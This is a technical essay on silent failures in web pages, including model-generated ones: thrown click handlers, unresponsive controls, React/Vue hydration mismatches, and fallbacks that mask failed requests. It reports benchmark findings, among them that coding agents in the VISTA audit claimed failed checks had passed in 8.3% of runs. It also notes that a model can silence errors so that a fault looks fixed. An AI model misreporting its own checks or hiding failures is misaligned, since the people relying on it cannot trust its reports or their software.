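Faults in asynchronous code make up a small share of the bugs in published studies of human-written code. In *From Logic to Toolchains*, Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026) classified 633 bugs from 16 open-source projects written mainly in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. They found the bugs by searching for commits, issues and pull requests about fixes. Two researchers labelled a subset by hand. A small language model trained on those labels classified the rest, and people checked its lower-confidence answers.

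| Type of bug | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Build tools and configuration | 172 | 27.2% |
| User interface | 76 | 12.0% |
| Asynchronous code and events, including missing awaits | 21 | 3.3% |
| Error handling, including unhandled rejections | 5 | 0.8% |

These figures probably understate the problem. A bug enters such a dataset only after someone has noticed and fixed it, and silent failures are hard to notice. The researchers also classified bugs by symptom rather than root cause, so a missing catch that left a list empty could count as a user-interface bug. Many of the projects are libraries, frameworks or developer tools, which may load data differently from a small shop.

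Timing causes other faults that a catch block won't fix. Tang and colleagues cite a 2017 study of concurrency bugs in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. Two-thirds of those bugs involved atomicity violations, in which other code runs between steps that should have happened together. In the shop, a customer could change the cart while the page was saving it.

Broken promises cause bugs that evade conventional tests, according to work by Alimadadi and colleagues cited in *Characterizing Structural Testability in JavaScript* (2026). Turcotte and colleagues built DrAsync, a tool that finds poor asynchronous coding patterns without running the program. To evaluate it, they used *npm-filter* (2022) to narrow about 40,000 repositories to 450 with working tests. They could rewrite many of the poor patterns by hand, using the tests to check that behaviour stayed the same. A poor pattern isn't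 always a bug, but code can contain one and still pass its tests.

The closest comparison found no more unsupervised asynchronous work in AI-written code than in human code. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) ran an automatic scanner on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files, matched by language and size. One of its checks looks for background work that no code supervises, which is close to a promise without a handler. It flagged 80 cases in the AI files and 96 in the human ones. An earlier comparison of 300 files from each group found 15 cases in AI files and 28 in human files.

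The same scanner found more problems with exception handling in the AI files, 263 against 185. That check looks for code that swallows errors, so the models may be more prone to writing code that catches errors and hides them than code that fails to catch them. The scanner reads code without running it, though, and some findings may be harmless. The files also include Python and server code, so the counts don't measure how often web pages fail.

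*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) checked 302,579 commits attributed to AI coding tools for problems they had introduced. None of the five most common problems in JavaScript and TypeScript involved promises. This is weak evidence that mistakes with promises are rare, because a common rule for finding ignored promises needs type information and isn't among the core rules of ESLint, the JavaScript checker used in the study.

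In the robustness checks of the *WebRISE* benchmark, pages generated by GPT-5.5 passed only 11.6% of 277 checks for a way to recover when an asynchronous operation fails, and 52.0% of 277 checks for a loading indicator. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the 14 models in the benchmark's main tests, but newer models have since overtaken it. The pages had to run without an outside server, so some of the missing recovery code may have been for operations that were unlikely to fail in the test. If a developer later connects such a page to a real server, the requests can fail and the recovery code will still be missing.

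## Click handlers that throw and controls that do nothing

A data request can fail without any user action, but the shop's "Add to cart" button fails only when someone clicks it. The page may then look exactly as it would if the browser had never received the click.

### From the click to the new number

In this version of the shop, one React component holds the cart and draws the counter and the buttons:

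```jsx
function Shop({ mugs }) {
  const [count, setCount] = useState(0);
  const [items, setItems] = useState([]);

  function addToCart(mug) {
    setCount(count + 1);
    const price = mug.price.toFixed(2);
    setItems([...items, { name: mug.name, price }]);
  }

  return (
    <>
      <span data-testid="cart-count">{count}</span>
      {mugs.map(mug =>
        <button key={mug.id} onClick={() => addToCart(mug)}>
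          Add to cart
        </button>)}
    </>
  );
}
```

When a customer clicks, the browser picks the topmost element under the pointer that accepts clicks, which here is the button. React listens for clicks at the top of the app and then calls the matching handlers in its components. According to React's *Responding to Events*, handlers for the capture stage run first, then the clicked element's onClick handler, then the onClick handlers of the elements that contain it.

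The button's handler calls addToCart, which calls two "set" functions. These queue new values for the component's state without changing the page. After the handler ends, React calls Shop again with those values and compares the new output with the previous one. Only one number differs, so React changes the counter's text in the DOM from 0 to 1, and the browser repaints that part of the screen.

### An exception halfway through

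Suppose the server sends each price as text, "12.50", instead of as a number. The page can still display the right price. But toFixed, which rounds a number to a set number of decimals, doesn't exist for text, so addToCart throws on its second line. By then it has already queued the new count, and React doesn't cancel a queued update because the handler threw afterwards. The harness from earlier would record this:

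```
click Add to cart exception TypeError: mug.price.toFixed is not a function
click Add to cart state     cart counter 1
```

If a click handler updates the cart counter but doesn't add the item, the counter shows 1 while the cart is empty. A screenshot taken after the click looks right because the counter changed as expected, and the customer discovers the problem at checkout.

If the price calculation came before setCount, the exception would end the handler before any state changed. The counter would stay at 0, and the button would appear to do nothing. That is still a fault, but the counter and the cart would match. It is therefore safer for a handler to change state only after all the code that might throw has run.

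A handler that throws partway through can also leave work half-finished on the server. It might reserve a mug and then throw before adding it to the cart, and the server would keep the reservation. Many handlers also disable their button at the start to prevent double clicks and enable it again at the end. An exception in between leaves the button disabled until the customer reloads the page, unless the code enables it in a finally block.

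### Why an error boundary does not help

When a click handler throws, the page stays on the screen because the handler doesn't draw it. React's *Synchronizing with Effects* distinguishes rendering code, which should only calculate what to show, from event handlers, which do things such as sending an order.

A React error boundary supplies substitute output when a component throws during rendering, because React then has no output for that component. If an event handler throws, React still has the output of the last successful render and leaves it in place. React's current reference describes the boundary's componentDidCatch method as a response to errors that child components throw during rendering. An older page, React's *Error Boundaries*, lists event handlers first among the places where boundaries don't catch errors. In version 19, however, a boundary does catch an error inside a transition,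 a mechanism for less urgent updates, if a component starts the transition through the useTransition function.

A click handler may finish but store an unusable value, such as undefined instead of the list of items, and the next render may then throw. The error boundary catches that error and shows its message, so this failure is easy to see.

A try/catch block inside the handler catches the handler's errors, but it doesn't replace an error boundary. React's *error-boundaries*, the documentation for a code-checking rule, warns that try/catch cannot catch errors that child components throw while rendering.

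*Error Handling*, from the React app framework RedwoodSDK, has sample code that listens on the window for uncaught errors in handlers and uses a separate React option for rendering errors. Both kinds of error send the user to an error page. This is drastic for one faulty button, but it makes a silent failure visible in any screenshot.

### Four reasons why a click does nothing

An exception is only one explanation for a button that seems dead. These four faults can leave the same picture after a click:

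| Cause | Example in the shop | Error in the console |
|---|---|---|
| The handler throws | The price is text, and the handler rounds it before changing the count | Yes, unless code catches or suppresses it |
| The button has no handler | The model wrote the button but no onClick | No |
| The handler runs but changes nothing visible | The mug goes into a list that no component displays | No |
| Another element receives the click | A transparent layer covers the button | No |

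The last three faults are valid programs as far as the browser is concerned. A clean console therefore doesn't show that a button works.

A button can lack a working handler even when the model wrote one. In the shop's earlier version without React, drawList replaces the saved product list with the current one. If the start-up code attached a handler to each saved button, the new buttons have none. The buttons then work only when the product request fails and the saved list stays on the page. Attaching one handler to the element around the list avoids this, because clicks on new buttons travel up to it.

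A handler that runs without visible effect is a familiar React mistake:

```js
items.push(mug);
setItems(items);
```

This code adds the mug to the existing array and passes that same array back to React. Because it is the same object as before, React normally skips the redraw. The mug is in memory but not on the screen, and it may appear later, when an unrelated click makes React draw the cart again.

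A transparent layer often comes from a pop-up that the page has faded out but not removed. Whether a test finds this fault depends on how it clicks. Playwright's click method checks that the button would receive the click. If another element is in the way, the method retries until it times out, then throws an error that identifies that element. The harness above would write the error on a "harness" line, while the page's console would stay empty. A script that calls the button's click() function from inside the page skips the check and runs the handler directly, so the test passes even though a user's mouse click wouldn't reach the button.

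### How a probe decides that a control works

An interaction probe is a program that operates a control and checks for a response. It records the page, clicks or types, waits, and records the page again. It may compare the page's structure, address, network requests or pixels, and each comparison can miss a real response or report one when the control did nothing.

| Change the probe looks for | A working control it misses | A broken control it passes |
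|---|---|---|
| Page structure | A button that redraws a chart on a canvas, which is a single element | A button that opens an empty dialog |
| Address | A tab that swaps the content in place | A link that changes the address but leads to a "not found" page |
| Network request | A cart counter that the browser keeps in memory | A dead button whose clicks an analytics script reports |
| Pixels | A "Copy link" button with no confirmation message | A button that only changes colour under the pointer |

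Combining the comparisons reduces missed responses. But if any change counts as success, each extra comparison gives a broken control another way to pass. A short wait after the click misses slow responses, while a long one picks up changes that the click didn't cause, such as a moving banner.

Guo and colleagues checked the VISTA benchmark's probe against human judgement. Three people looked at screenshots from before and after interactions with 24 controls. When the probe checked the URL to detect navigation, its results matched theirs only 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was −0.20, slightly worse than guessing. The URL could stay the same while the content changed, or change while the page displayed a fallback. Checking for the expected content change instead raised agreement to 88% and kappa to 0.68.

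The improvement is large, but the 88% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 24 controls. The human judges saw only screenshots, so the comparison cannot show whether the probe would detect a save that never reached the server.

Automatic tests can wrongly fail pages with unusual controls. *Beyond Static Charts* (2026) tests generated pages whose controls change a chart. Its automatic test used Playwright to change each control's value and checked whether the chart updated, but it could reject working pages because the models built sliders and menus in non-standard ways. The researchers then tested by hand all 502 of the 1,000 generated pages that had passed their other checks, and the controls changed the chart correctly in 493. They didn't report testing the failed pages by hand. They expected that broken links between control and chart in those pages would cause faults the other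 checks already caught.

A control can respond to a click without doing what it should. *UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks models to build apps from screenshots, describes a language-learning exercise with a "CHECK" button. In the version by the model Kimi K2.5, the button moves the learner on without checking the answer, so a probe looking for any change would pass it. In the benchmark's music app, four models drew pads that react to the pointer but make no sound, which could satisfy a pixel comparison. Kimi K2.5 built pads that play notes, but none of the four comparisons can detect sound.

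The safest probe checks for a particular outcome, but somebody has to specify the right outcome for every control. For the shop, the probe would add a mug, open the cart and check that the mug is there. The half-finished handler described earlier would fail this test, even though it would pass a test of the counter.

### How many controls do nothing

VISTA, UI2App, *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* and EvoWeb all give figures for controls that don't respond, rather than for thrown errors. The first three don't report how many of the failed clicks raised an exception. EvoWeb's figures are for apps that agents keep changing.

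For VISTA's web tasks, annotators marked 3,253 controls in the designs of ten applications. They recorded where each control belongs, what kind of interaction it needs and, for links, which page it should open. Coding agents then built each application with a working server and database. The evaluator looks for each important control in the running app and operates it according to its type, for example by typing into a field or flipping a switch. Control *i* gets a placement score Lᵢ and a behaviour score Bᵢ, both between 0 and 1. The joint score for *n* controls is

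S = (L₁B₁ + … + LₙBₙ) / n

A perfectly placed button doesn't earn any joint score if it does nothing. The model Grok 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor had the best joint score on the web tasks, at 0.553.

In an audit of web apps from 12 systems, Guo and colleagues found at least one control with no detected response in 90.1% of the scored deliveries. Most controls may still have worked, because a single unresponsive control is enough to count an app. If each of *n* controls fails independently with probability *p*, the share of apps with at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 200 controls, a failure rate of 1.15% gives 90%. VISTA's designs average about 325 marked controls, although the score leaves out decorative ones. A small rate of false alarms from the probe could therefore account for much of the 90.1%.

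The average behaviour score is better evidence of a widespread problem. It was 0.543 across 14 systems, far too low for occasional false alarms to explain. But the score also includes zeros for apps that didn't launch and pages the evaluator couldn't reach, so it reflects more than buttons that do nothing.

The agents' instructions may have contributed, because none of the eight checks they listed for completion before finishing required clicking every control. The checks included starting the app from scratch, logging in and comparing each page with its design. The agents' reports were also unreliable. In 8.3% of the audited runs, an agent reported that a failed check had passed.

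*Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* reports a much smaller figure for unresponsive controls but measures something different. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recreated 103 real web pages from screenshots, each under two kinds of prompt. A browser agent then attempted a series of steps on each copy, and the researchers sorted 959 failed runs by cause.

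| Cause of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An element is missing or the agent cannot find it | 45.4% |
| The page is blank or does not load | 7.4% |
| A link leads to the wrong place or nowhere | 5.8% |
| A pop-up blocks the agent | 5.7% |
| The agent repeats itself until it runs out of steps | 4.0% |
| The agent stops before a required action | 2.9% |
| The control is there but does not visibly respond | 2.1% |
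| Other causes, including faulty state | 26.7% |

The benchmark's 2.1% category is named "Event Handler Not Bound", but its method can't confirm that a handler is missing. A language model compared the agent's actions with the expected ones and wrote a reason for each failure, and pattern-matching rules then sorted the reasons into categories. Two people relabelled 50 of the reasons, and the rules matched their joint answer in 42 cases. The procedure doesn't examine the page's console, so it may put a handler that throws in the same category as a missing one.

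The category contains only about 20 runs, which probably understates the problem. Each run gets a single cause, so a run attributed to a missing search box isn't also counted for a dead button later in the same task. Some handlers that ran without updating the page may be under "other". The pop-up category comes closest to counting intercepted clicks, but it covers visible cookie banners and login windows, not transparent layers. The table also lists 94 failed runs for GPT-5 with the plain prompt, although its reported success rate of 31% on 103 pages implies 71.

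UI2App has the clearest examples of controls that look right and do nothing. Chen and colleagues gave six models 95 sets of screenshots and asked for working React apps, including the interactions the screenshots implied. The interaction score covers seven kinds of behaviour, such as toggles, forms and search, and gives more weight to state that must persist across pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best visual score, 73.2 out of 100, but scored only 8.1 for interaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.3 for visuals and 36.8 for interaction. Both models now have successors.

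A model assigned most of these interaction scores by reading the code and screenshots, without clicking anything. People also operated 45 of the apps. They and the scoring model agreed on whether an interaction worked, partly worked or failed in 81.8% of 868 comparisons, and they ranked the six models being compared in the same order. The scores are therefore reasonable for comparing models but less dependable for judging a single button.

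In one online shop generated by GPT-5.4, clicking "Add to Cart" changed the cart badge to 1, but the cart page still showed an empty cart. The half-finished handler described earlier would look the same to a customer, but here the cart page never read the list of items.

GPT-5.4 also built a text editor with a formatting toolbar above a document area. When the testers typed into the document, the page did not change. The document area was an ordinary block of page content that doesn't accept typed text, and the toolbar icons had no handlers, so there was no code behind the controls that could throw an exception.

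## Mismatches between server-rendered and browser-rendered pages

To render a page, the server runs its components, turns their output into HTML and sends it, so the user can see the page before the JavaScript arrives. The buttons have no code attached until hydration, when the browser runs the same components again and attaches their event handlers. A mismatch occurs if the two runs produce different output.

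### The delivery time, step by step

Next.js is a framework that adds server rendering to React. In a Next.js version of the shop, this component writes the delivery line:

```jsx
'use client';

export function DeliveryLine({ arrival }) {
  const time = new Date(arrival).toLocaleTimeString('en-GB', {
    hour: '2-digit', minute: '2-digit'
  });
  return <p>{`Order now, arrives Thursday by ${time}`}</p>;
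}
```

A component marked "use client" can still run on the server as well as in the browser. The arrival time is `2026-06-18T14:00:00Z`, or 14:00 UTC. The toLocaleTimeString function converts it to the time zone of whichever computer runs the code. The server runs in UTC, and the customer is in Berlin, which is two hours ahead in June.

1. The server runs DeliveryLine and sends `<p>Order now, arrives Thursday by 14:00</p>`. The browser displays it.
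2. The JavaScript arrives, and React runs DeliveryLine in the browser. This first render produces a paragraph ending in "16:00".
3. React compares that output with the existing DOM. Both have a paragraph in the same place, but the text differs.
4. React discards the server's HTML for that part of the page and renders it again in the browser. The line now ends in "16:00", which is correct for Berlin.

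Next.js' *How to prevent flash before hydration* explains that React starts again from the nearest error boundary or Suspense boundary, so the boundaries around a component determine how much React discards. A Suspense boundary is a component that shows a placeholder until its contents are ready. Without one around the delivery line, a single mismatched digit may cause React to redraw the whole shop.

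### What the frameworks repair and what they log

Vue and Svelte are alternatives to React, and they usually get server rendering from the frameworks Nuxt and SvelteKit, respectively. All of them expect the server and browser renders to match, but they handle mismatches differently.

| Mismatch | What stays on the page | Development console | Production console |
|---|---|---|---|
| React: text or structure | The browser's version, after a redraw | Detailed error | Numbered error |
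| React: attribute | Often the server's value | Warning | Nothing |
| Vue: text or structure | The browser's version | Detailed warning and a general error | One general error per page |
| Vue: attribute | Usually the server's value | Detailed warning and a general error | Nothing by default |
| Svelte: image address or raw HTML block | The server's value | Warning | Not documented |
| Svelte: structure | The browser's version, after a redraw | Warning | Not documented |

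An attribute is a setting on an HTML element, such as the address a link opens. React's *hydrateRoot* does not guarantee that React will correct mismatched attributes, because mismatches are rare in most apps and checking every attribute would take too much computing time.

Vue makes a similar compromise. The code in Vue.js' *All files / runtime-core/src hydration.ts* overwrites server-rendered text that differs from the browser's version, but in production it doesn't normally check whether attributes match. It still attaches event handlers and sets form field values again. Developers can turn on detailed mismatch warnings in production, but Vue.js' *Compile-Time Flags* recommends this only for debugging because it adds code to the app.

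Svelte's *Runtime warnings* explains that when an image's address differs between the server and the browser, Svelte keeps the server's value because correcting it could make the browser download the image again. The page lists no warning for ordinary text that differs, so the delivery time shown in an online shop built with Svelte could change during hydration without a warning.

With the harness from earlier, a production build of the React shop would record something like this line, shortened here:

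```
load              exception Error: Minified React error #418; ...
```

The Vue version would record:

```
load              console   Hydration completed but contains mismatches.
```

Neither React's nor Vue's entry identifies the delivery line. React reports the mismatch through the same channel as an uncaught exception, so a harness that counts exceptions will count the mismatch even though React has already recovered. Vue prints its message only once, however many mismatches the page has.

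Developers can replace React's default error report by passing hydrateRoot a callback named onRecoverableError. The callback receives the error and the component stack, which is the chain of components that led to the error. If the callback is empty, React still redraws the page, but the console shows no error. A callback that sends the error to a monitoring service leaves a request in the network log instead. React's own tests use the callback to record errors. In *Revert to client render on text mismatch (#23354)*, the server renders "good", the browser renders "bad", and the callback stores the resulting error.

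The suppressHydrationWarning attribute changes the page as well as the log:

```jsx
<p suppressHydrationWarning>{`Order now, arrives Thursday by ${time}`}</p>
```

React now keeps the server's text and discards the browser's. The error disappears from the console, but the customer in Berlin still sees 14:00. A model told only to clear the console could add this attribute and make the fault worse.

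The attribute has legitimate uses. Next.js recommends pairing it with a small script that writes the correct local time into the HTML before the browser first paints the page. React then keeps the corrected text. The attribute applies only one level deep, so putting it on the page's outermost element won't silence mismatch warnings throughout the page.

Vue's data-allow-mismatch attribute also silences the message, but unlike React, Vue still replaces the server's text with the browser's. Silencing the same error would leave 14:00 on the React page and 16:00 on the Vue page.

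### The usual causes

Each of these lines can produce one result on the server and another in the browser:

| Cause | Example | Server | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time zone | `new Date(arrival).toLocaleTimeString()` | 14:00 | 16:00 |
| Current time | `<p>{Date.now()}</p>` | The time of the server's render | A later time |
| Random value | `<input id={String(Math.random())} />` | One identifier | Another identifier |
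| Locale | `<b>{(12.5).toLocaleString()}</b>` | 12.5 | 12,5 |
| Browser storage | `typeof window === 'undefined' ? 0 : localStorage.getItem('count')` | 0 | 3 |
| Invalid nesting | `<p><div>Free delivery</div></p>` | Text inside the paragraph | Text after the paragraph |
| Browser extension | `<body data-extension="on">` | No such attribute | The attribute is there |

The localStorage object holds data saved in the customer's browser, which the server can't see. Vue.js' *Server-Side Rendering (SSR)* states that code using browser-only objects such as "window" throws errors when it runs on the server. The check in the table prevents that error but can create a less obvious fault. The cart counter is 0 in the server's HTML and 3 in the browser's first render.

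Random values cause a similar problem. A developer might put `crypto.randomUUID()` in the function that sets a component's starting state, expecting it to run only once. According to Next.js, the function still runs during server rendering. Next.js can report the unstable value while it prepares the HTML, before a browser is involved.

Invalid nesting causes a mismatch even when the component returns the same output on the server and in the browser. HTML doesn't allow a div inside a paragraph, so the browser closes the paragraph when it reaches the div. The page's structure then no longer matches what React or Vue renders in the browser. *Client Side Hydration*, from the Vue-based framework Quasar, shows a less obvious case in tables, where browsers add a missing tbody element around the rows.

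Some mismatches have causes outside the app's code. Next.js's *Text content does not match server-rendered HTML* lists browser extensions, content delivery networks that modify the HTML in transit, and iOS, which can turn phone numbers into links before hydration. A test harness that runs a clean copy of Chromium on Linux won't reproduce the changes iOS makes.

A harness can also hide the time-zone fault by running the server and browser on the same computer. Both then format the time in the same way, and the mismatch appears only when a customer in another time zone visits. Next.js suggests starting the development server with different settings from the browser:

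```
TZ=UTC LANG=ja_JP.UTF-8 next dev
```

React 19.3 added a way to exclude components from server rendering when they need values available only in the browser (React, 2026). When a component calls `use(browser())`, the server sends the placeholder from the nearest Suspense boundary instead. The delivery line could start as "Order now for fast delivery" and show the local time after hydration. The text still changes, but without causing a mismatch. The placeholder stays if the JavaScript never runs.

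### From a harmless difference to a page without handlers

The mildest mismatches change how text is formatted but not what it means, as when a price goes from "12.50" to "12,50". React may still redraw part of the page, but the customer loses only a little time. The mismatch in the delivery line is more serious because someone may plan around the earlier time.

A wrong attribute can do more damage because it may never be corrected. Suppose the server links the main photograph to the blue mug, but the browser code reads the customer's last choice and generates a link to the red one. In a production build, React or Vue can leave the blue mug's address in place without logging anything. The photograph looks normal, but clicking it opens the wrong product.

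Redrawing can make the page flash, and the new elements lose anything that existed only in the old ones. In an example from Next.js, one component's mismatch makes React rebuild another component whose text a script had already corrected. The script doesn't run again, so a mismatch in the delivery line could undo a corrected date elsewhere within the same boundary.

Customers can also lose input. If someone starts typing in the search box before hydration, React may replace the box, and the text in it, while recovering from a mismatch. Vue can overwrite the text even without a mismatch, because it sets the field's value again during hydration. A click made before the JavaScript arrives may do nothing. In Vue's guide, for example, a server-rendered counter button doesn't count until Vue runs in the browser. These losses may leave no entry in either log.

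A server-rendered button can appear before hydration makes it respond to clicks, so a test harness that clicks it immediately may report a working button as unresponsive. Waiting for hydration avoids this false alarm, but the test then can't detect input lost before hydration. Testing early input therefore requires a separate run, preferably with a delayed JavaScript file.

In the most severe cases, hydration can attach event handlers to the wrong elements, according to React's documentation. In a shopping cart, for example, the "Remove" button beside a blue mug might remove a red one instead. Nuxt's documentation warns that handlers may not attach properly, so buttons and forms don't work.

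A failed hydration can also cause errors later. In *Update of component prop before hydration causes hydration to fail*, maxsjoblomws describes a Vue 3.5.13 page where hydration failed because a component's input changed before the component had hydrated. Each later change to that input caused another error. A harness that tags errors with the latest click would link these errors to that click instead of the failed hydration.

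Handlers also never attach if the main JavaScript file fails to load, although this is a failed request rather than a mismatch. In a React app that renders only in the browser, the same failure leaves a blank page. A server-rendered shop page still shows its photographs, prices and "Add to cart" buttons, but the buttons do nothing. The network log contains the failed script request, but a screenshot looks normal.

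### Comparing the page before and after hydration

A screenshot taken before recovery shows "arrives Thursday by 14:00", and one taken afterwards shows "arrives Thursday by 16:00". Even a judge who sees both may mistake the change for an ordinary update.

The harness can compare the two moments by opening the page once with JavaScript disabled and once with it enabled. This code uses the browser from the earlier program and sets its time zone to Berlin:

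```js
async function deliveryLine(javaScriptEnabled) {
  const context = await browser.newContext({
    javaScriptEnabled,
    timezoneId: 'Europe/Berlin'
  });
  const page = await context.newPage();
  await page.goto(process.argv[2]);
  await page.waitForTimeout(1000);
  const text = await page.getByText('Order now').textContent();
  await context.close();
  return text;
}

console.log('server ', await deliveryLine(false));
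console.log('browser', await deliveryLine(true));
```

If the server runs in UTC, the output is:

```
server  Order now, arrives Thursday by 14:00
browser Order now, arrives Thursday by 16:00
```

The server-rendered and browser-rendered pages can differ even when hydration succeeds. The shop updates its product list after the page opens, and `use(browser())` replaces a placeholder on purpose. Some server-rendered content also needs a script to move it into place, so it is missing when JavaScript is off. A mismatch error in the console shows that the framework detected an unexpected difference.

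To find invalid nesting, the harness also needs the server's original HTML. Quasar recommends comparing that HTML with the DOM just before hydration, which reveals any repairs the browser made while parsing.

This comparison misses the React page with suppressHydrationWarning because that page shows 14:00 both times. Quasar's guide also suggests comparing a direct visit with navigation inside the app. If the customer opens the shop's "About" page first and then follows a link to the mugs, the browser renders the delivery line with no server HTML to preserve. The line then shows 16:00, revealing that the time shown on the direct visit was wrong.

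### Evidence from generated code

There appears to be no published measurement of how often model-generated Next.js, Nuxt or SvelteKit code causes hydration mismatches. Many benchmarks can't measure this because their apps never hydrate, so they record no mismatches regardless of the quality of the generated code. A plain HTML page has scripts, but they don't render its components a second time and compare the result with the first render. A browser-only React app usually starts with an empty container, which React doesn't support hydrating with hydrateRoot. The app instead uses createRoot to build its contents in the browser, with no server-rendered content to match.

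The closest available evidence comes from WebUIProof, in which Tsai and colleagues asked eight commercial and open models to write Next.js pages. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest failure rate, with 30.4% of its pages failing to build or render, and Llama 3 405B had the highest, at 47.3%. Newer models have replaced both. The paper's four types of build error don't include hydration mismatches, which occur only after a successful build. An agent then tested the working pages, but a mismatch would affect the score only if it broke something that a test checked.

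A study of mismatches would need to run each app with the browser in a different time zone and locale from the server. It should count affected pages instead of log entries, because Vue prints at most one general error per page. It should test production builds to see which errors reach customers' consoles, and development builds to find attribute mismatches that production builds don't report. It would also need to record the framework's version, since React 19.3 fixed a false mismatch report for a security attribute called a nonce.

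## Fallbacks that hide failed loads and caught errors

React replaces mismatched content automatically. Developers and models also write their own fallbacks for images that don't load and requests that fail. These fallbacks often keep a page usable, but they can remove the only visible sign of a fault.

### Substitutes for a missing file

Suppose the photograph blue-mug.jpg is missing from the shop's server. Without a fallback, the browser draws a broken-image icon, and anyone looking at the page can see that something failed. Five common fallbacks hide such failures. For the font row, suppose a font file is missing too.

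| Fallback | On the screen | In the network log |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement set by onerror | A drawing of a mug | 404 for the photograph, then 200 for the drawing |
| Background colour | A plain blue panel | 404 for the photograph |
| Substitute font | The shop's name in another typeface | 404 for the font file |
| Placeholder service | A grey box marked "800 × 400" | 404 for the photograph, then 200 from the service |
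| Cached copy | The blue mug, as on the last visit | 200, supplied from the cache |

An onerror replacement takes one attribute:

```html
<img src="/images/blue-mug.jpg" alt="Blue mug" width="800" height="400"
     onerror="this.onerror = null; this.src = '/images/mug-outline.png'">
```

When the photograph fails to load, the browser fires an error event at the image, and the handler replaces the image's address with that of a fallback. The handler also removes itself because, as jQuery's *error event* warns, the event would otherwise fire indefinitely if the fallback were missing too. *How to Fix Broken Images in HTML with onerror*, from fallback.pics, also recommends keeping the image's dimensions stable. This is good for the customer, but it prevents a layout shift that would have been another clue in the screenshot. The harness's capturing listener still records the photograph's original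 address because it runs before the image's own handler.

A background colour needs no JavaScript:

```css
.banner { background: steelblue url('/images/blue-mug.jpg') center / cover; }
```

When a CSS background has both a colour and a photograph, the browser paints the photograph over the colour. If the photograph fails to load, the user sees a plain panel that could look deliberate. No image element exists to receive an error event, so a capturing error listener records nothing. The only evidence of the failure is the 404 and Chrome's message about it.

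Fonts work similarly. A stylesheet lists them in order of preference, and if one fails to load, the browser uses the next one available. The customer reads the same words, so the change is usually harmless. Icon fonts are an exception because they store pictures as characters. If the cart icon comes from an icon font that fails to load, the customer may see an empty square or the word "shopping_cart" instead.

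A placeholder service is a server that supplies stand-in images, often at a size given in the address. fallback.pics, which runs one, advises against putting private values in that address. A model with no photograph may also write a placeholder address as the image's main source. The request then succeeds, and the log records only a 200 status. A harness can still find these images by searching the log for the addresses of known placeholder services.

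A service worker is a script that can answer a page's requests from stored files. If it has a copy of the photograph, it can return that without contacting the shop's server, so returning customers see the blue mug while new ones see a broken icon. A test harness usually starts with an empty browser profile, so it gets the new customer's page. To test the returning customer's page, it has to load the page once, break the photograph and load the page again. Some service workers try the server first and use the copy only if fetch rejects. Fetch doesn't reject on a 404, so these workers pass it to the page.

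HTML's picture element lists several sources for one image, but the browser picks one before it downloads anything, so the element isn't a sixth fallback for failed loads. A type attribute on each source lets the browser skip formats it doesn't support. Without that attribute, according to WHATWG's *Embedded content*, the browser won't try another source after fetching a file in an unsupported format.

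### A missing file with status 200

On a server that answers unknown paths with the app's home page and status 200, the version with the onerror replacement leaves this log:

```
load              response  200 /images/blue-mug.jpg
load              console   Did not load: http://localhost:3000/images/blue-mug.jpg
load              response  200 /images/mug-outline.png
```

A check for statuses of 400 or above finds nothing. The only evidence of the failure is the "Did not load" line, which comes from the harness's own capturing listener. The version with the background colour doesn't trigger that line and produces only a single 200 response, as a working page would.

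In *Why img onerror Doesn't Trigger on HTTP 404* (2026), a developer describes an image host that sent a valid image with a 404 status, and the browser fired no error event. jQuery's documentation states that the event relies on HTTP status codes, but in this case it depended on whether the browser could read the image.

A harness can catch the home page by comparing what the browser asked for with what the server says it sent:

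```js
page.on('response', r => {
  const type = r.headers()['content-type'] || '';
  if (r.ok() && r.request().resourceType() === 'image' && !type.startsWith('image/'))
    record('type', type + ' ' + path(r.url()));
});
```

For the missing photograph, this adds a line containing "text/html". Some servers mislabel real images and browsers display them anyway, so each such line needs checking.

### The same request written two ways

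If the address /api/products doesn't exist, the same server answers that request with its home page too. The status is 200, so a check of response.ok passes. Then response.json() throws on the HTML. This version of the loading code fails openly:

```js
async function loadProducts() {
  const response = await fetch('/api/products');
  if (!response.ok) throw new Error('Status ' + response.status);
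  const data = await response.json();
  return data.products;
}

try {
  drawList(await loadProducts());
} catch (error) {
  console.error(error);
  showMessage('We could not update the prices. Please try again.');
}
```

This one hides the failure:

```js
async function loadProducts() {
  try {
    const response = await fetch('/api/products');
    const data = await response.json();
    return data.products;
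  } catch {
    return sampleMugs;
  }
}

drawList(await loadProducts());
```

Both versions catch the error, so neither leaves an unhandled promise rejection. In the open version, the saved list stays on the screen with a message above it, and the console has the SyntaxError. In the other, the catch block returns six invented mugs. An async function that returns a value fulfils its promise, so as far as the browser is concerned the call succeeded. The page then replaces its saved prices with invented ones, and the harness records one line about the request:

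```
load              response  200 /api/products
```

A working shop leaves the same line. If the server had sent a 500, the network log would still have shown it, because a catch block can't remove a response from the log.

A catch block can also return an empty list instead of sample products. The page then reads "No products yet.", as in the earlier example of an unhandled error, but the console shows no exception. A catch block can also report success. Parris describes a function that tries to save data and returns the status "ok" whether or not the save worked. In the shop, that would display "Saved for later" even if a lost connection had prevented the save.

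The LessWrong post *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* describes a function that returns 0 when a database query fails. If the number is a price, the product becomes free. The function logs a warning, but the calling code can't distinguish this 0 from a real one. The post also notes that the function's catch block hides programming mistakes, such as a misspelt table name, which testers may miss.

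### Who finds out about the failure

Fallbacks keep an app usable when part of it fails. A customer can still buy a mug if its photograph doesn't load, and an old price list marked as old is more useful than a blank page. Removing every catch block would make faults easier to find, but one failed request for reviews could then stop people from buying anything.

Parris proposes a standard called failure truthfulness, under which a system's output should accurately reflect whether the system succeeded or failed. For a web page, a practical test is whether the user or the site's operator learns of the failure.

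| Fallback in the shop | Customer knows | Operator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Saved prices with a message, and an error report to the operator | Yes | Yes |
| A drawing in place of the photograph, with a 404 in the server's log | No | Yes |
| Invented mugs, and an error report to the operator | No | Yes |
| Invented mugs, with the home page and status 200 | No | No |

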